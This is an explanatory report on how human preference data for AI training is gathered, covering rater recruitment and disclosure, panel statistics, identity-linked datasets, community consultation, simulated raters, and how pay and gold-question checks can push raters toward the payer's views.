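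Chua and colleagues likewise accept pooling where disagreement comes from noise or error. Pooling also suits raters whose job, in Coyne's terms, is to extend the developer's own judgment. Shirali and colleagues add that one shared policy can be preferable even when people disagree, because on some questions a common standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preference. They would base such a policy on the average of the groups' rewards, but pooled comparisons generally aren't enough to determine that average.

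A developer can't tell from the pooled data alone which situation they are in. A rate of 0.66 could come from 30% of raters who hold a different view, or from a uniform crowd in which everyone picks A 66% of the time. The developer can distinguish the two by knowing which comparisons came from the same person, because members of a cohesive minority will repeatedly choose B. Shirali and colleagues show that two linked comparisons per rater are enough to estimate how much raters' values vary, and so to correct part of the error in direct preference optimization. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to research that favors asking for three-way comparisons or other richer feedback when a developer can't observe which group a rater belongs to.

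## Choosing raters and reaching affected communities

Linking each rater's comparisons can reveal a minority only if some of its members are raters. Developers decide whom to recruit, which prompts each rater sees and how much the responses differ. Any of these choices can leave a group out of the data. Developers need a separate approach to reach affected communities.

### What developers disclose about their raters

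Developers published the most about their raters in 2022 and 2023. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation of six model families from five companies: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. He found rater demographics only for early projects by OpenAI and Anthropic, and none for recent models, so the figures below describe past raters.

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic, early assistant research (2022) |
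|---|---|---|
| Recruited through | Upwork and Scale AI (40 contractors) | Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% US | US only |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 90% with an undergraduate or master's education | Over 70% with an undergraduate or master's education |
| Identity | About half men and half women, 5% non-binary or other | 68% White, 10% LGBTQ+ |
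| Selection | Agreement with OpenAI's researchers, skill at spotting sensitive content | The most prolific workers, with no filter for agreement |

Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who those people were. Chalkidis found no information about how raters were recruited for Gemma or Qwen.

The newest developer documents add little information about who the raters are. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, but the section on crowd workers doesn't give their number, countries or demographics. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU AI Act, that it and its vendors create training data, partly with "experienced professionals", whom it doesn't describe further. Google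 DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's training data but doesn't identify whose preferences they are.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard of 13 developers, includes a point for disclosing data workers' pay, locations and labor protections. Developers averaged 9.2 out of 34 on the section that contains this item, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored three or less. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the same project, reproduces Google's answers. Google scored zero on the sources of its human-made data, its instructions to workers and its labor practices. It withheld the sources, saying that detailed information about training data helps attackers manipulate it. That may be a reason to keep vendors' names secret, but a table of raters' ages and countries seems unlikely to help an attacker. A developer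 can earn the labor-practices point without disclosing anything about its raters' religion, ethnicity or disabilities.

Academic researchers often leave out the same information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors often reported how they recruited raters and how much material the raters covered, but often omitted raters' demographics, language proficiency and pay. The model's extractions agreed only moderately with a human-checked standard, but about as well as human readers agreed with one another.

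Many public datasets lack even an anonymous code for each rater. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) lists several widely used examples, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. Without these codes, nobody can use the datasets to check whether the same raters were repeatedly outvoted.

### Who ends up on a panel

Suppose a group makes up a share $q$ of the population and a developer assigns $n$ randomly chosen raters to each item. The chance that exactly $k$ of them belong to the group is

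$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

If a group makes up 10% of the rater pool and panels of five are drawn at random, the chance that a panel has no members of the group is $0.9^5$, or 59%. About 33% of panels have one member and 7% have two. Only 0.9% have three or more, the number the group needs to win a majority vote on its own.

| Raters per item | Panels with no member of a 10% group | Panels where the group has a majority |
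|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 31% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 7% | Under 0.001% |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone from a minority group, but the group is less likely to win a majority vote. A developer who buys more ratings per item and still keeps only the majority label therefore makes the minority's position slightly worse. The extra ratings help only if the developer keeps the individual answers. If a group makes up a share $q$ of the rater pool, a panel needs $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-q)$ raters, rounded up, to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. That is 29 raters for a 10% group and 59 for a 5% group.

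Developers who collect one judgment per comparison have no panel of raters for any comparison. If they assign 10,000 comparisons at random, a group that makes up 10% of raters would supply about 1,000 judgments, and the developers would have no direct record of the group's views on the other 9,000 or so. A model can extrapolate from the 1,000 if the developers know which judgments came from the group.

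The size of the whole pool matters too. If OpenAI had drawn its 40 InstructGPT contractors at random from some population, it could have expected to hire four people from a group that made up 10% of that population. It would have had a 67% chance of hiring nobody from a group that made up 1%. Even if the four people supplied thousands of comparisons, the reward model would learn about their group only from their individual tastes.

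### Four ways to choose raters

Random sampling gives every member of a population the same chance of selection. It suits cases where raters stand in for the public, either as evidence of public opinion or, in Coyne's terms, as holders of authority. It requires a list of the population and a high response rate, and a crowd-work platform offers neither. A random sample of a platform's members represents only those members.

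With quotas, a developer decides in advance how many raters it wants from each group and recruits until it has them. Quotas guarantee that a group is present, and they work without a list to sample from. But the people recruited may be unusual members of their group, partly because of ordinary hiring filters. For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 crowd workers using filters for English fluency and past approval ratings. They dropped two others who answered in Spanish because the researchers could not interpret the replies reliably. That is sensible in a small study, but a developer using the same filters would hear only from immigrants who write fluent English.

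Quotas on separate attributes can also miss combinations of them. A pool of ten could be half women and half Black without including any Black women. To prevent this, a developer has to set a quota for each combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, so 20 people in each would mean 600 raters.

Oversampling means recruiting more people from a small group than its population share would give, then correcting for this in any overall figure. Each answer from group $g$ gets the weight

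$$w_g = \frac{\text{population share of } g}{\text{sample share of } g}$$

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 raters and wants to know what fraction of people find a response acceptable. The table shows the 95% margins of error when opinion is evenly divided.

| Sample | Margin for the 10% group | Margin for the majority | Margin for the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the group, 900 others | ±9.8 points | ±3.3 points | ±3.1 points |
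| 500 from the group, 500 others, corrected | ±4.4 points | ±4.4 points | ±4.0 points |

In the second sample, group members' answers get a weight of 0.2 and everyone else's a weight of 1.8. The margin of error for the whole population grows by about one point, while the margin for the group shrinks by more than half. This sample is the best choice when the aim is to compare groups or to find out whether a minority disagrees at all. Weighting works much less well when a sample has too few group members. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters belonged to the group, the developer could give their answers a weight of five, but its estimate for the group would still rest on 20 people, with a margin of error of about 22 points.

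The remaining option is to send certain items to the people they concern. Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts are about deafness, and each gets five ratings. If all 1,000 ratings of those prompts come from deaf people, the developer learns far more about deaf people's views than it would from a random panel giving about the same number of ratings. This approach fits cases where the group knows something that outsiders miss. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested a version of it in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, using 25,500 online comments and separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither. Raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on which comments about these groups they judged toxic.

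Routing fails when nobody realizes that an item concerns the group. In the college chatbot example, the question about choosing a university doesn't mention poverty, so a filter for prompts about low-income students would miss it, and the lack of information about the Pell Grant in the answer would go unnoticed. A developer can guard against this by also sending the group a random sample of the other items and checking for unexpected disagreement.

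### Datasets that record who rated what

Researchers have built several datasets that keep raters' identities attached to their judgments.

| Dataset | Raters | Material |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models |
| DICES (2023) | Pools of 173 and 123 people | 990 and 350 chatbot conversations |
| DIVE (2025) | People recruited by combinations of demographic traits | Images generated from 1,000 prompts |
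| Community Alignment (2026) | People in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons |

PRISM participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to several models about subjects they chose and scored the answers. The dataset records what different people want to discuss as well as which answers they like. But because participants wrote their own prompts, they hardly ever judged the same responses. If two groups give different scores, researchers have to work out whether the groups disagreed or had different conversations.

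*DICES Dataset* (2023) takes the opposite approach by having many people judge the safety of the same conversations. In the smaller part, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, and the dataset stores their votes as distributions for each demographic group. Researchers can use it to test different ways of combining votes, or to draw thousands of simulated panels of five and see how often the verdict changes. For a group of 25 raters, the margin of error on any single conversation is about 20 percentage points, so the data are more reliable for a group's general tendencies than for its view of one conversation.

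DIVE extends the method to pictures. Its paper, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), reports that demographic groups differ in what they consider harmful. The researchers collected written comments so that others could see the reasons. They also hired raters trained on safety policy but recorded no demographics for them. When the two kinds of rater disagree, DIVE can't separate the effect of policy training from that of differences in background.

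Gowaikar and colleagues use a dataset with a small group of raters, in which 22 people made 19,990 comparisons of street scenes from Montreal. The organizers chose participants to include underrepresented groups by ethnicity, gender, sexuality and age. Each person made at least 500 comparisons, which is enough to learn their individual taste well. But the comparisons can't show whether that taste is typical of any group, because each category within those four attributes includes only a few people.

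All these datasets except the Montreal one sort people by fixed traits such as age and ethnicity. Arzberger and colleagues question whether such labels capture what matters. They asked 30 participants to judge the fairness of short texts and to say which parts of their identity had shaped each judgment. The relevant parts changed from text to text, and some participants imagined another person's position instead of relying on their own. The study is too small to establish how common this is, but it suggests that a group difference in a dataset is an average over members for whom the trait mattered a great deal and others for whom it didn't matter at all. A developer can tell some of these cases apart by asking raters for their reasons, but this takes time. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on a task with two rounds of judgments.

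### When the responses leave nothing to disagree about

Recruiting the right people achieves little if the responses they compare are nearly alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that the responses usually are. They first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each one, chose among four responses: two written to express opposite values, one balanced and one from a standard model.

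Most of the response sets varied along two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones. The other contrasts self-expression values with survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial number of people fell in each of the four quadrants formed by the two scales.

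Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the responses were secular and favored self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human participants' scores. When they drew four responses from the same model, as a developer would to set up a comparison, the set contained a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help.

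This severely limits what preference data can reveal about demand for traditional responses. If the four responses are independent draws, a 15% chance of seeing at least one traditional response means that about 4% of single responses are traditional. About 8% of pairs would then include one. If a tenth of the raters prefer traditional responses, fewer than 1% of all comparisons would give one of those raters a chance to choose one. In the funeral case, a developer whose model produces only A and B would learn that the minority prefers B to A but would learn nothing about C.

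To test the consequences, Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each of the four values, using four common training and prompting methods. All four methods worked poorly with the responses in PRISM, even though these had been sampled in the ordinary way from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. All four methods worked substantially better with the new responses than with those from the 21 models.

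The team used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset. It includes more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The result is limited by its reliance on an AI judge to classify the models' responses, which was 80% to 91% accurate on examples whose values the researchers knew. The two scales also leave out most of what minorities might care about. A model asked for "diverse values" will produce obvious contrasts, which may not include the one that matters to deaf people or to a small religious community. Members of such groups could write some of the candidate responses.

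### Consulting communities as groups

Ratings record people's reactions to what a developer chooses to show them. People who meet to discuss a system can also object to the question being asked, describe a harm nobody had listed, or agree on a rule.

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for drawing out communities' norms through discussion. They met with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States and used language models' outputs to start the discussions. These moved from general themes to norms and then to written rules, which participants reviewed. Bergman and colleagues concluded that deliberation brings out views that people hold but would not volunteer on a rating form. The study leaves open whether a model trained on the resulting rules would serve these groups better.

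The benefit of discussion is clearest when the harm is subtle. For *"I Wouldn't Say Offensive But..."*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) ran 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot and discussed its answers. Participants often found harmful stereotypes that were not openly hostile. A rater asked only whether a response is toxic could mark many of those answers as acceptable.

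Communities can also supply the test material. For *WinoQueer* (2023), Felkner, Chang and colleagues surveyed LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes they encounter and turned the answers into a test of bias in language models. They then tried to reduce the bias with further training, and found that social media posts by members of the community worked better than news articles about it.

Written guidelines are the most direct way to bring such work into current training. A community's rule in a rubric or constitution applies to every relevant response, however small the community's share of the raters, so it gives a small group far more influence than pooling its members' comparisons with everyone else's would. This makes it important to check whether other members of the community agree with the rule.

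Finding people from affected communities is often the hard part. The disability claimants in the earlier example are unlikely to be on a crowd-work platform, and some can't use an ordinary rating interface. An advice center or disabled people's organization could invite them, provide interpreters and accessible formats, and vouch for the purpose of the work. Its clients are still a selected group, because they are the claimants who looked for help. Leaders of such organizations may also have different priorities from their members. Chalkidis raises a similar worry, known as elite capture, about open schemes for collecting feedback.

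Confident speakers can sway a group discussion, so a workshop may hide the views of a minority within the minority. Asking participants for private answers before and after the discussion would show whether that happened. Participants may also have to relive bad experiences, and Arzberger and colleagues found that even written reflection could leave crowd workers feeling exposed.

### The charge of token participation

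Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization invites people to contribute, takes their knowledge and labor, and makes the same decisions it would have made without them. It can then cite the consultation when anyone complains. The charge applies easily to AI training because the developer chooses the community, the questions and the sample outputs, and decides afterward which suggestions to use. If it has already settled what to build and whether to release it, participants can affect only details.

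Chalkidis's survey supports part of this criticism. He found that developers set their models' objectives internally, and that none of the mainstream projects he examined regularly applied research on participatory methods. But the survey also includes a counterexample, in which researchers working with Anthropic gathered principles from about 1,000 US adults. These participants wanted AI systems to be understanding of people with disabilities and adaptable to their needs. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude 3's constitution, and Chalkidis thinks it probably came from this study.

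That case answers one version of the charge, because the participants' contribution seems to have changed the document that trains the model. It doesn't answer the complaint about power, since Anthropic was free to ignore them. To meet the charge more fully, a developer could:

- consult people before it fixes the system's purpose, when "don't build this" is still a possible answer;
- publish what participants recommended, what it adopted, and its reasons for rejecting the rest;
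- test whether the finished model behaves differently as a result, and let participants see the findings;
- commit itself in advance to accept the outcome on some questions.

The last of these is the most demanding and is a poor fit for a small workshop, because a dozen invited people are not the random or representative selection that Coyne requires for authority. Their input can still be good evidence, and a developer that describes it as evidence has less to justify than one that presents it as the community's consent.

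### Simulated raters

The evidence so far is against asking an AI model to answer as a deaf person or a devout Muslim would, instead of asking members of those groups. A developer might do this because recruitment is slow and AI models are cheap.

In *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as members of their own group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. The models also gave a narrower range of answers than people did. Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Text from the internet rarely comes with its author's identity, so much of what a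 model learns about a group comes from what others write about it. Training to predict likely text also favors typical answers over unusual ones. Changing the prompts reduced these problems but did not remove them.

Giving the model more information about a real person helps only a little. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) used detailed survey answers from individual Americans to simulate each person, then compared these "twins" with the real people in 19 studies. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged about 0.2. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or less moderate political views, many of whom ordinary recruitment also misses.

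That correlation limits how much simulation can add to a real sample. Suppose a developer surveys 100 members of a group and uses twins of the whole group to make the estimate more precise. Even with unlimited twins, the best linear correction reduces the variance by the square of the correlation, here 4%, which makes surveying 100 people about as informative as surveying 104.

Relying only on simulated answers is riskier, because adding more of them doesn't reduce their bias. If 40% of a group would accept a response but the simulation predicts 60%, then 100,000 simulated raters will give an estimate of 60% with a margin of error of 0.3 points. Thirty real members would give a margin of error of about 18 points, but if the developer sampled them well, their estimate would not be biased away from 40%. The developer could discover the simulation's error only by asking real members, which it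 is least likely to have done for groups that are hard to recruit.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses in Hindi than in English. The researchers didn't ask the models to imitate anyone, but a simulated Indian rater's values may also depend on the language of the prompt, which would be another source of error.

Models are more useful for preparing questions than for answering them. The same survey showed that a model can write a response reflecting traditional values when asked for variety, though it seldom does so unprompted. This requires knowing only that some people hold those values, not how many do or which of two such responses they would choose. A developer can also use simulated raters to test a questionnaire or suggest which prompts might concern a particular group, then put the questions to the group's members.

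## Paying raters without steering their answers

Raters recruited for their own views may still repeat the developer's, because they depend on the developer for income. The developer writes the instructions, chooses the gold questions, sets the pay and decides whom to keep, often through a data company that also depends on its business. Researchers and journalists have documented these arrangements in some detail, but the main studies did not measure whether they changed raters' answers, so claims about that effect are mostly inference.

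### How raters learn what the client wants

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes fieldwork from 2019 at two firms that labeled images for other companies. The firm in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighborhoods, at $1.70 an hour, then the legal minimum. The firm in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture or the label.

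People at both firms defined quality roughly as doing what the client expects. Raters who were unsure of a label asked a team leader, who could pass the question to a quality analyst and then to the client, and they seldom settled doubts among themselves. For one project in Sofia, the client told raters to label each face in a set of photos with a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities. The researcher on site thought these labels were hard to assign, but the raters called them obvious. The firm's founder said that in cases of doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say".

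On a project in Buenos Aires, a prospective client gave raters video from a gas station and let them invent the vehicle categories. The team tried to guess what the client would value, and one rater remarked that they weren't used to such ambiguity. She also recalled an earlier job on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she then concluded that she had been wrong all along. If that reaction is common, a payer can change what raters believe as well as what they report, and asking them again confidentially would not recover their original view.

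Miceli and colleagues chose firms with clear hierarchies because they expected power to be easier to trace there. They did not compare labels made under different conditions, so the study can't show how many labels would have differed if raters had been freer. The study also concerns pictures of cars and faces, and people may give way more readily about those than about religion or politics.

### Tests, rejected work and removal

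*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 45% had no other job. Some 86% said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension.

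In interviews, raters described how their work on disputed questions was graded. A rater in Texas said she had to meet a 97% accuracy target, but the documents it was based on did not cover many of the responses she and her colleagues had to judge. A former worker at Outlier, a rating platform, said the company treated subjective projects as objective. When a reviewer from outside the worker's field marked the work down, managers suggested raising the average with more good work instead of appealing.

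The two organizations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages describe only the respondents, not the whole workforce. The report does not describe anyone who lost work for holding a minority view. But it is reasonable to infer from it that a rater who doesn't know why the company rejected her work can't tell which opinions are safe, and that the obvious guess is whatever the client or most other people would say.

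Whether a rejection also costs the rater money depends on the platform. Australia's ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, reports that Chinese platforms often pay only after checking that work meets preset standards, while US platforms generally pay on submission. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a US marketplace for small online tasks, was an exception because clients paid only for work they accepted. Krista Pawloski, a longtime worker on the site, writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times, that clients could refuse payment without consequences.

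Some instructions bring the client's own opinions directly into raters' answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite a rater for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, who said managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini model when they didn't know something. The raters were working on Google's AI models, so Gemini's answers could return to Google as human feedback.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that some contractors lost their places on ChatGPT-related projects for using AI on evaluation tasks. They had broken a rule, which is different from disagreeing with the client. The rule protects independence, because a rater who copies an AI's verdict contributes no view of her own.

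### Secrecy and insecure work

Many raters don't know whom they are working for. Clients on Mechanical Turk used pseudonyms, although Pawloski felt fairly sure that one was Google after a day of saying "Hey Google" into a microphone. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a Mercor recruiting email that describes the customers as "the research teams behind leading AI models".

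Keeping the client's identity secret helps raters answer independently, because they can't tailor their answers to a company's known opinions if they don't know which company it is. But they also can't judge what their work is for, and a nondisclosure agreement may stop them from complaining about it in public.

Insecure work can also push raters into making judgments they are poorly placed to make. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, the former journalist whose first Mercor project ended within days, was offered another on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before its introductory meeting. She accepted because she had just lost the earlier work and needed the next month's rent, and she worked until she had to sleep. The task included judging whether a chatbot had used a suitable tone with people who seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing their English. Users like these would have been better placed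 than she was to judge the tone.

Higher pay doesn't necessarily help. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes a rate more than 25 times the survey's median. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors together earn over $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. What matters for dependence is how much a rater would lose if the payer dropped her:

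$$\text{weekly loss} = h\,(w - w')$$

Here $h$ is her weekly hours, $w$ her hourly wage and $w'$ the hourly wage she could earn elsewhere. The median respondent in the survey worked 29 paid hours a week. At those hours, someone who earns $15 an hour and could earn $14 elsewhere would lose $29 a week. A professional who earns $150 an hour and could earn $50 elsewhere would lose $2,900. Someone who earns $15 an hour and has no alternative would lose her full weekly pay of $435.

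Even raters who can move between platforms may lose a lot of pay by moving. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertised wages on December 4, 2026, for jobs open to US residents. For a typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. A rater who values a place on the highest-paying platform has a reason to be careful there.

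### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, after 21 years. Amazon claimed in its documentation that the service had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, nobody outside the company knew how many were still active. Researchers had used it for many datasets.

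Some of the people who relied on Mechanical Turk are hard for developers to reach otherwise. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she turned to the site after a serious illness, and that it drew single parents, caregivers and disabled people. She rejects the argument that they freely chose low pay, saying she had no meaningful alternative. In the union survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability. Rating work done from home can therefore bring disabled people into a rater pool, but it also brings in people who can't easily afford to lose the work.

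Workers on Mechanical Turk had some protection against any single client, because they could refuse one client's tasks and take another's, and they warned one another about bad clients. But Amazon could suspend a worker, which cut them off from every client at once.

The companies now recruiting raters act as middlemen for AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among them. A person with accounts at several may still be working for the same few developers. The middlemen can also depend on a few clients. In 2024, Chang noted on the labor-law blog OnLabor that Google was ending an $83 million contract with Appen, which supplied people to rate Google's search results. A supplier that could lose a contract that large has little reason to defend raters who disagree with the client.

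### A contract between payer and rater

Developers have a real problem to solve, because they can't see how carefully a rater is working. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat the relationship as a contract. The developer checks a rater's answers to $n$ gold questions. It pays a base wage $W_0$, plus a bonus $W_b$ if the rater passes. The rater chooses a level of care $\theta$ to maximize

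$$U(\theta) = P_n(\theta)\,G(W_0+W_b) + \big(1-P_n(\theta)\big)\,G(W_0) - E(\theta)$$

where $P_n(\theta)$ is the chance of passing, $G$ is how much the rater values the money, and $E$ is the cost of the effort. The rater adds care until the extra chance of a bonus is no longer worth the extra effort:

$$P_n'(\theta)\,\big[G(W_0+W_b)-G(W_0)\big] = E'(\theta)$$

The developer sets the wage, bonus and pass mark with this response in mind, and must offer enough to keep the rater from leaving.

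The paper compares the developer's best result under this contract with the result it could get by observing raters' care directly. With $n$ gold questions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so moving from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by about 58%. An ordinary statistical test improves much faster, but the people it tests don't adjust their effort in response. Under this contract, a rater who is almost certain to pass can take less care until she is close to the pass mark.

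Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions. The answers should be certain, because a question that divides careful people can't show whether someone chose thoughtfully or at random. The questions should also resemble the ordinary items in format and content, so that raters treat both alike. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, and suggest picking the comparisons a reward model is most confident about, which people can then check.

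In an experiment with 90 raters on the platform Prolific, questions chosen this way separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Raters counted as accurate if their other answers matched the expected labels, so the experiment doesn't show how careful raters who disagree with those labels would fare.

The model also doesn't account for a careful rater who disagrees with the majority. In one version, a careful rater answers according to the whole population's preferences, and a careless one flips a coin. If the population's preference on each item is certain, a rater who takes care on a fraction $\theta$ of items gives the expected answer $(1+\theta)/2$ of the time. A score of 95% therefore implies care on 90% of items. A dissenter who scored 84% would appear to have taken care on only 68% of items and guessed on the rest.

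### How a cutoff removes a minority

Suppose a developer ignores the certainty criterion and 20% of its gold items are contested. The key gives the majority's answer. A majority rater matches the key 95% of the time on every kind of item. A minority rater does just as well on the uncontested items but matches the key on only 40% of the contested ones. Their expected scores are:

$$\text{majority: } 0.95 \qquad\qquad \text{minority: } 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.84$$

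The two raters are equally careful. If the developer requires 90%, their chances of passing depend on the length of the test.

| Gold questions | Majority rater passes | Minority rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 30% |
| 50 | 96% | 11% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

A longer test removes fewer majority raters by mistake, but it removes more minority raters. The 50-question test would reduce a pool of 800 majority and 200 minority raters to about 770 and 22, cutting the minority's share from 20% to under 3%. In practice, the 22 would probably include many whose views were already closest to the majority's, so a developer that gave them more weight to restore the group's share would mostly amplify those views.

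A minority rater who needs the job might adapt instead. She can reach an expected score of 90% by matching the key on 70% of contested items ($0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$), which means suppressing half of her disagreements. Good gold questions catch lazy raters because they look like ordinary questions, so she can't do this on the test items alone. She has to guess the payer's answer throughout the dataset, including on comparisons that nobody checks.

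If every minority rater adapted in this way, the share of all judgments on contested items that differ from the majority's answer would fall from about 16% to 10%. The developer would see higher scores and better agreement, and might well conclude that its quality control was working.

Using only gold items with certain answers removes the unfairness, since both raters then expect 95%. Such items are hard to find because a reward model trained on pooled data can assign a high probability to an answer that a small group rejects. If 95% of raters prefer response A with probability 0.99 and the other 5% prefer it with probability 0.05, the pooled preference for A is 94%. A developer could ask several members of each relevant group to answer the candidate items and keep only those on which each group agrees. This should exclude few good items about drug doses, but it may exclude every item about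 funeral customs, a topic on which the developer shouldn't use gold items.

### Why more raters don't cancel a shared pull

Suppose raters score a response from 0 to 100. Each person's answer differs from the population's true average by a shared pull toward the payer, $b$, plus a personal deviation with standard deviation $s$. If the personal deviations are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ answers is

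$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Only the term $s^2/n$ shrinks as the developer hires more people. The table uses $b = 5$ and $s = 20$.

| Raters | Squared error with the pull | Squared error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 29 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 25.4 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 25.04 | 0.04 |

Sixteen raters who felt no pull would give a more accurate average than 10,000 who did. The five-point figure is only an illustration, because neither the fieldwork nor the union survey gives a value for $b$, which could be near zero on harmless questions.

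Reweighting groups does not remove $b$, the amount by which raters shift their answers toward what they think the payer wants. If every group shifts by the same amount, every weighted average shifts by that amount too. If only the minority shifts, giving it more weight increases the error. For example, suppose the majority's true average is 80 and the minority's is 30, but minority raters report an average of 50 because they think the payer would like a higher score. With population weights of 80% and 20%, the developer gets 74 instead of 70. With equal weights, it gets 65 instead of 55. Equal weighting gives the minority more influence, but it also increases the effect of the payer's presumed preference from 4 points to 10.

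The pull of pay on raters' answers doesn't show up in ordinary data, because it moves answers in the same direction and may even make them more consistent. A developer could estimate part of it by randomly offering half its raters a bonus for matching an answer key and the other half flat pay, then comparing their answers to the same contested item. With 500 people in each half and opinion about evenly divided, the difference would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. For a minority that made up a fifth of each half, the margin would be about 14 points, so the developer would need to oversample that group or use many items. The experiment would still miss any pull that affects both halves equally, such as a wish to be hired again.

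### When the payer may set the standard

A developer can fairly reply that it often wants to steer its raters. When raters only extend the developer's judgment, in Coyne's sense, the developer may set both the specification and the answer key. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardization isn't harmful in itself, but they consider it dangerous when it is guided only by profit. Many of the raters they met also preferred clear instructions, which made hard deadlines easier to meet.

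This defense holds only if raters know what the specification is, and it doesn't cover results that the developer presents as evidence of what the public or a particular community believes.

Unpaid participation would not produce a more independent panel either. Ten unpaid hours would cost the median respondent in the union survey $150 in lost wages, about a third of a week's earnings. Many of the people Kauffman describes could not take part, which would tilt the panel toward people with savings and spare time. The danger comes from making money or future work depend on a rater's answer. Jury pay is a better model, since a court that pays jurors does so whatever verdict they reach.

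### Remedies

Each of the following deals with part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that does not depend on agreement | The reward for guessing the key | The threat of removal | Another way to detect careless work |
| Appeals | Mistaken rejections and suspensions | A biased standard, if the appeal applies it | Time from qualified reviewers |
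| Published instructions | Hidden steering | Open steering | Easier gaming and lost trade secrets |
| Several funders | The pull of any one payer | Interests the funders share | Coordination |
| A panel run by a third party | The developer's control over hiring and removal | The third party's need for money | Fees and slower changes |
| Worker organizations | Fear of speaking up and sudden loss of income | The absence of affected people who aren't raters | Higher pay and longer notice |
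| Community organizations | Raters' isolation from the group they speak for | Dependence on grants | Staff time and outreach |

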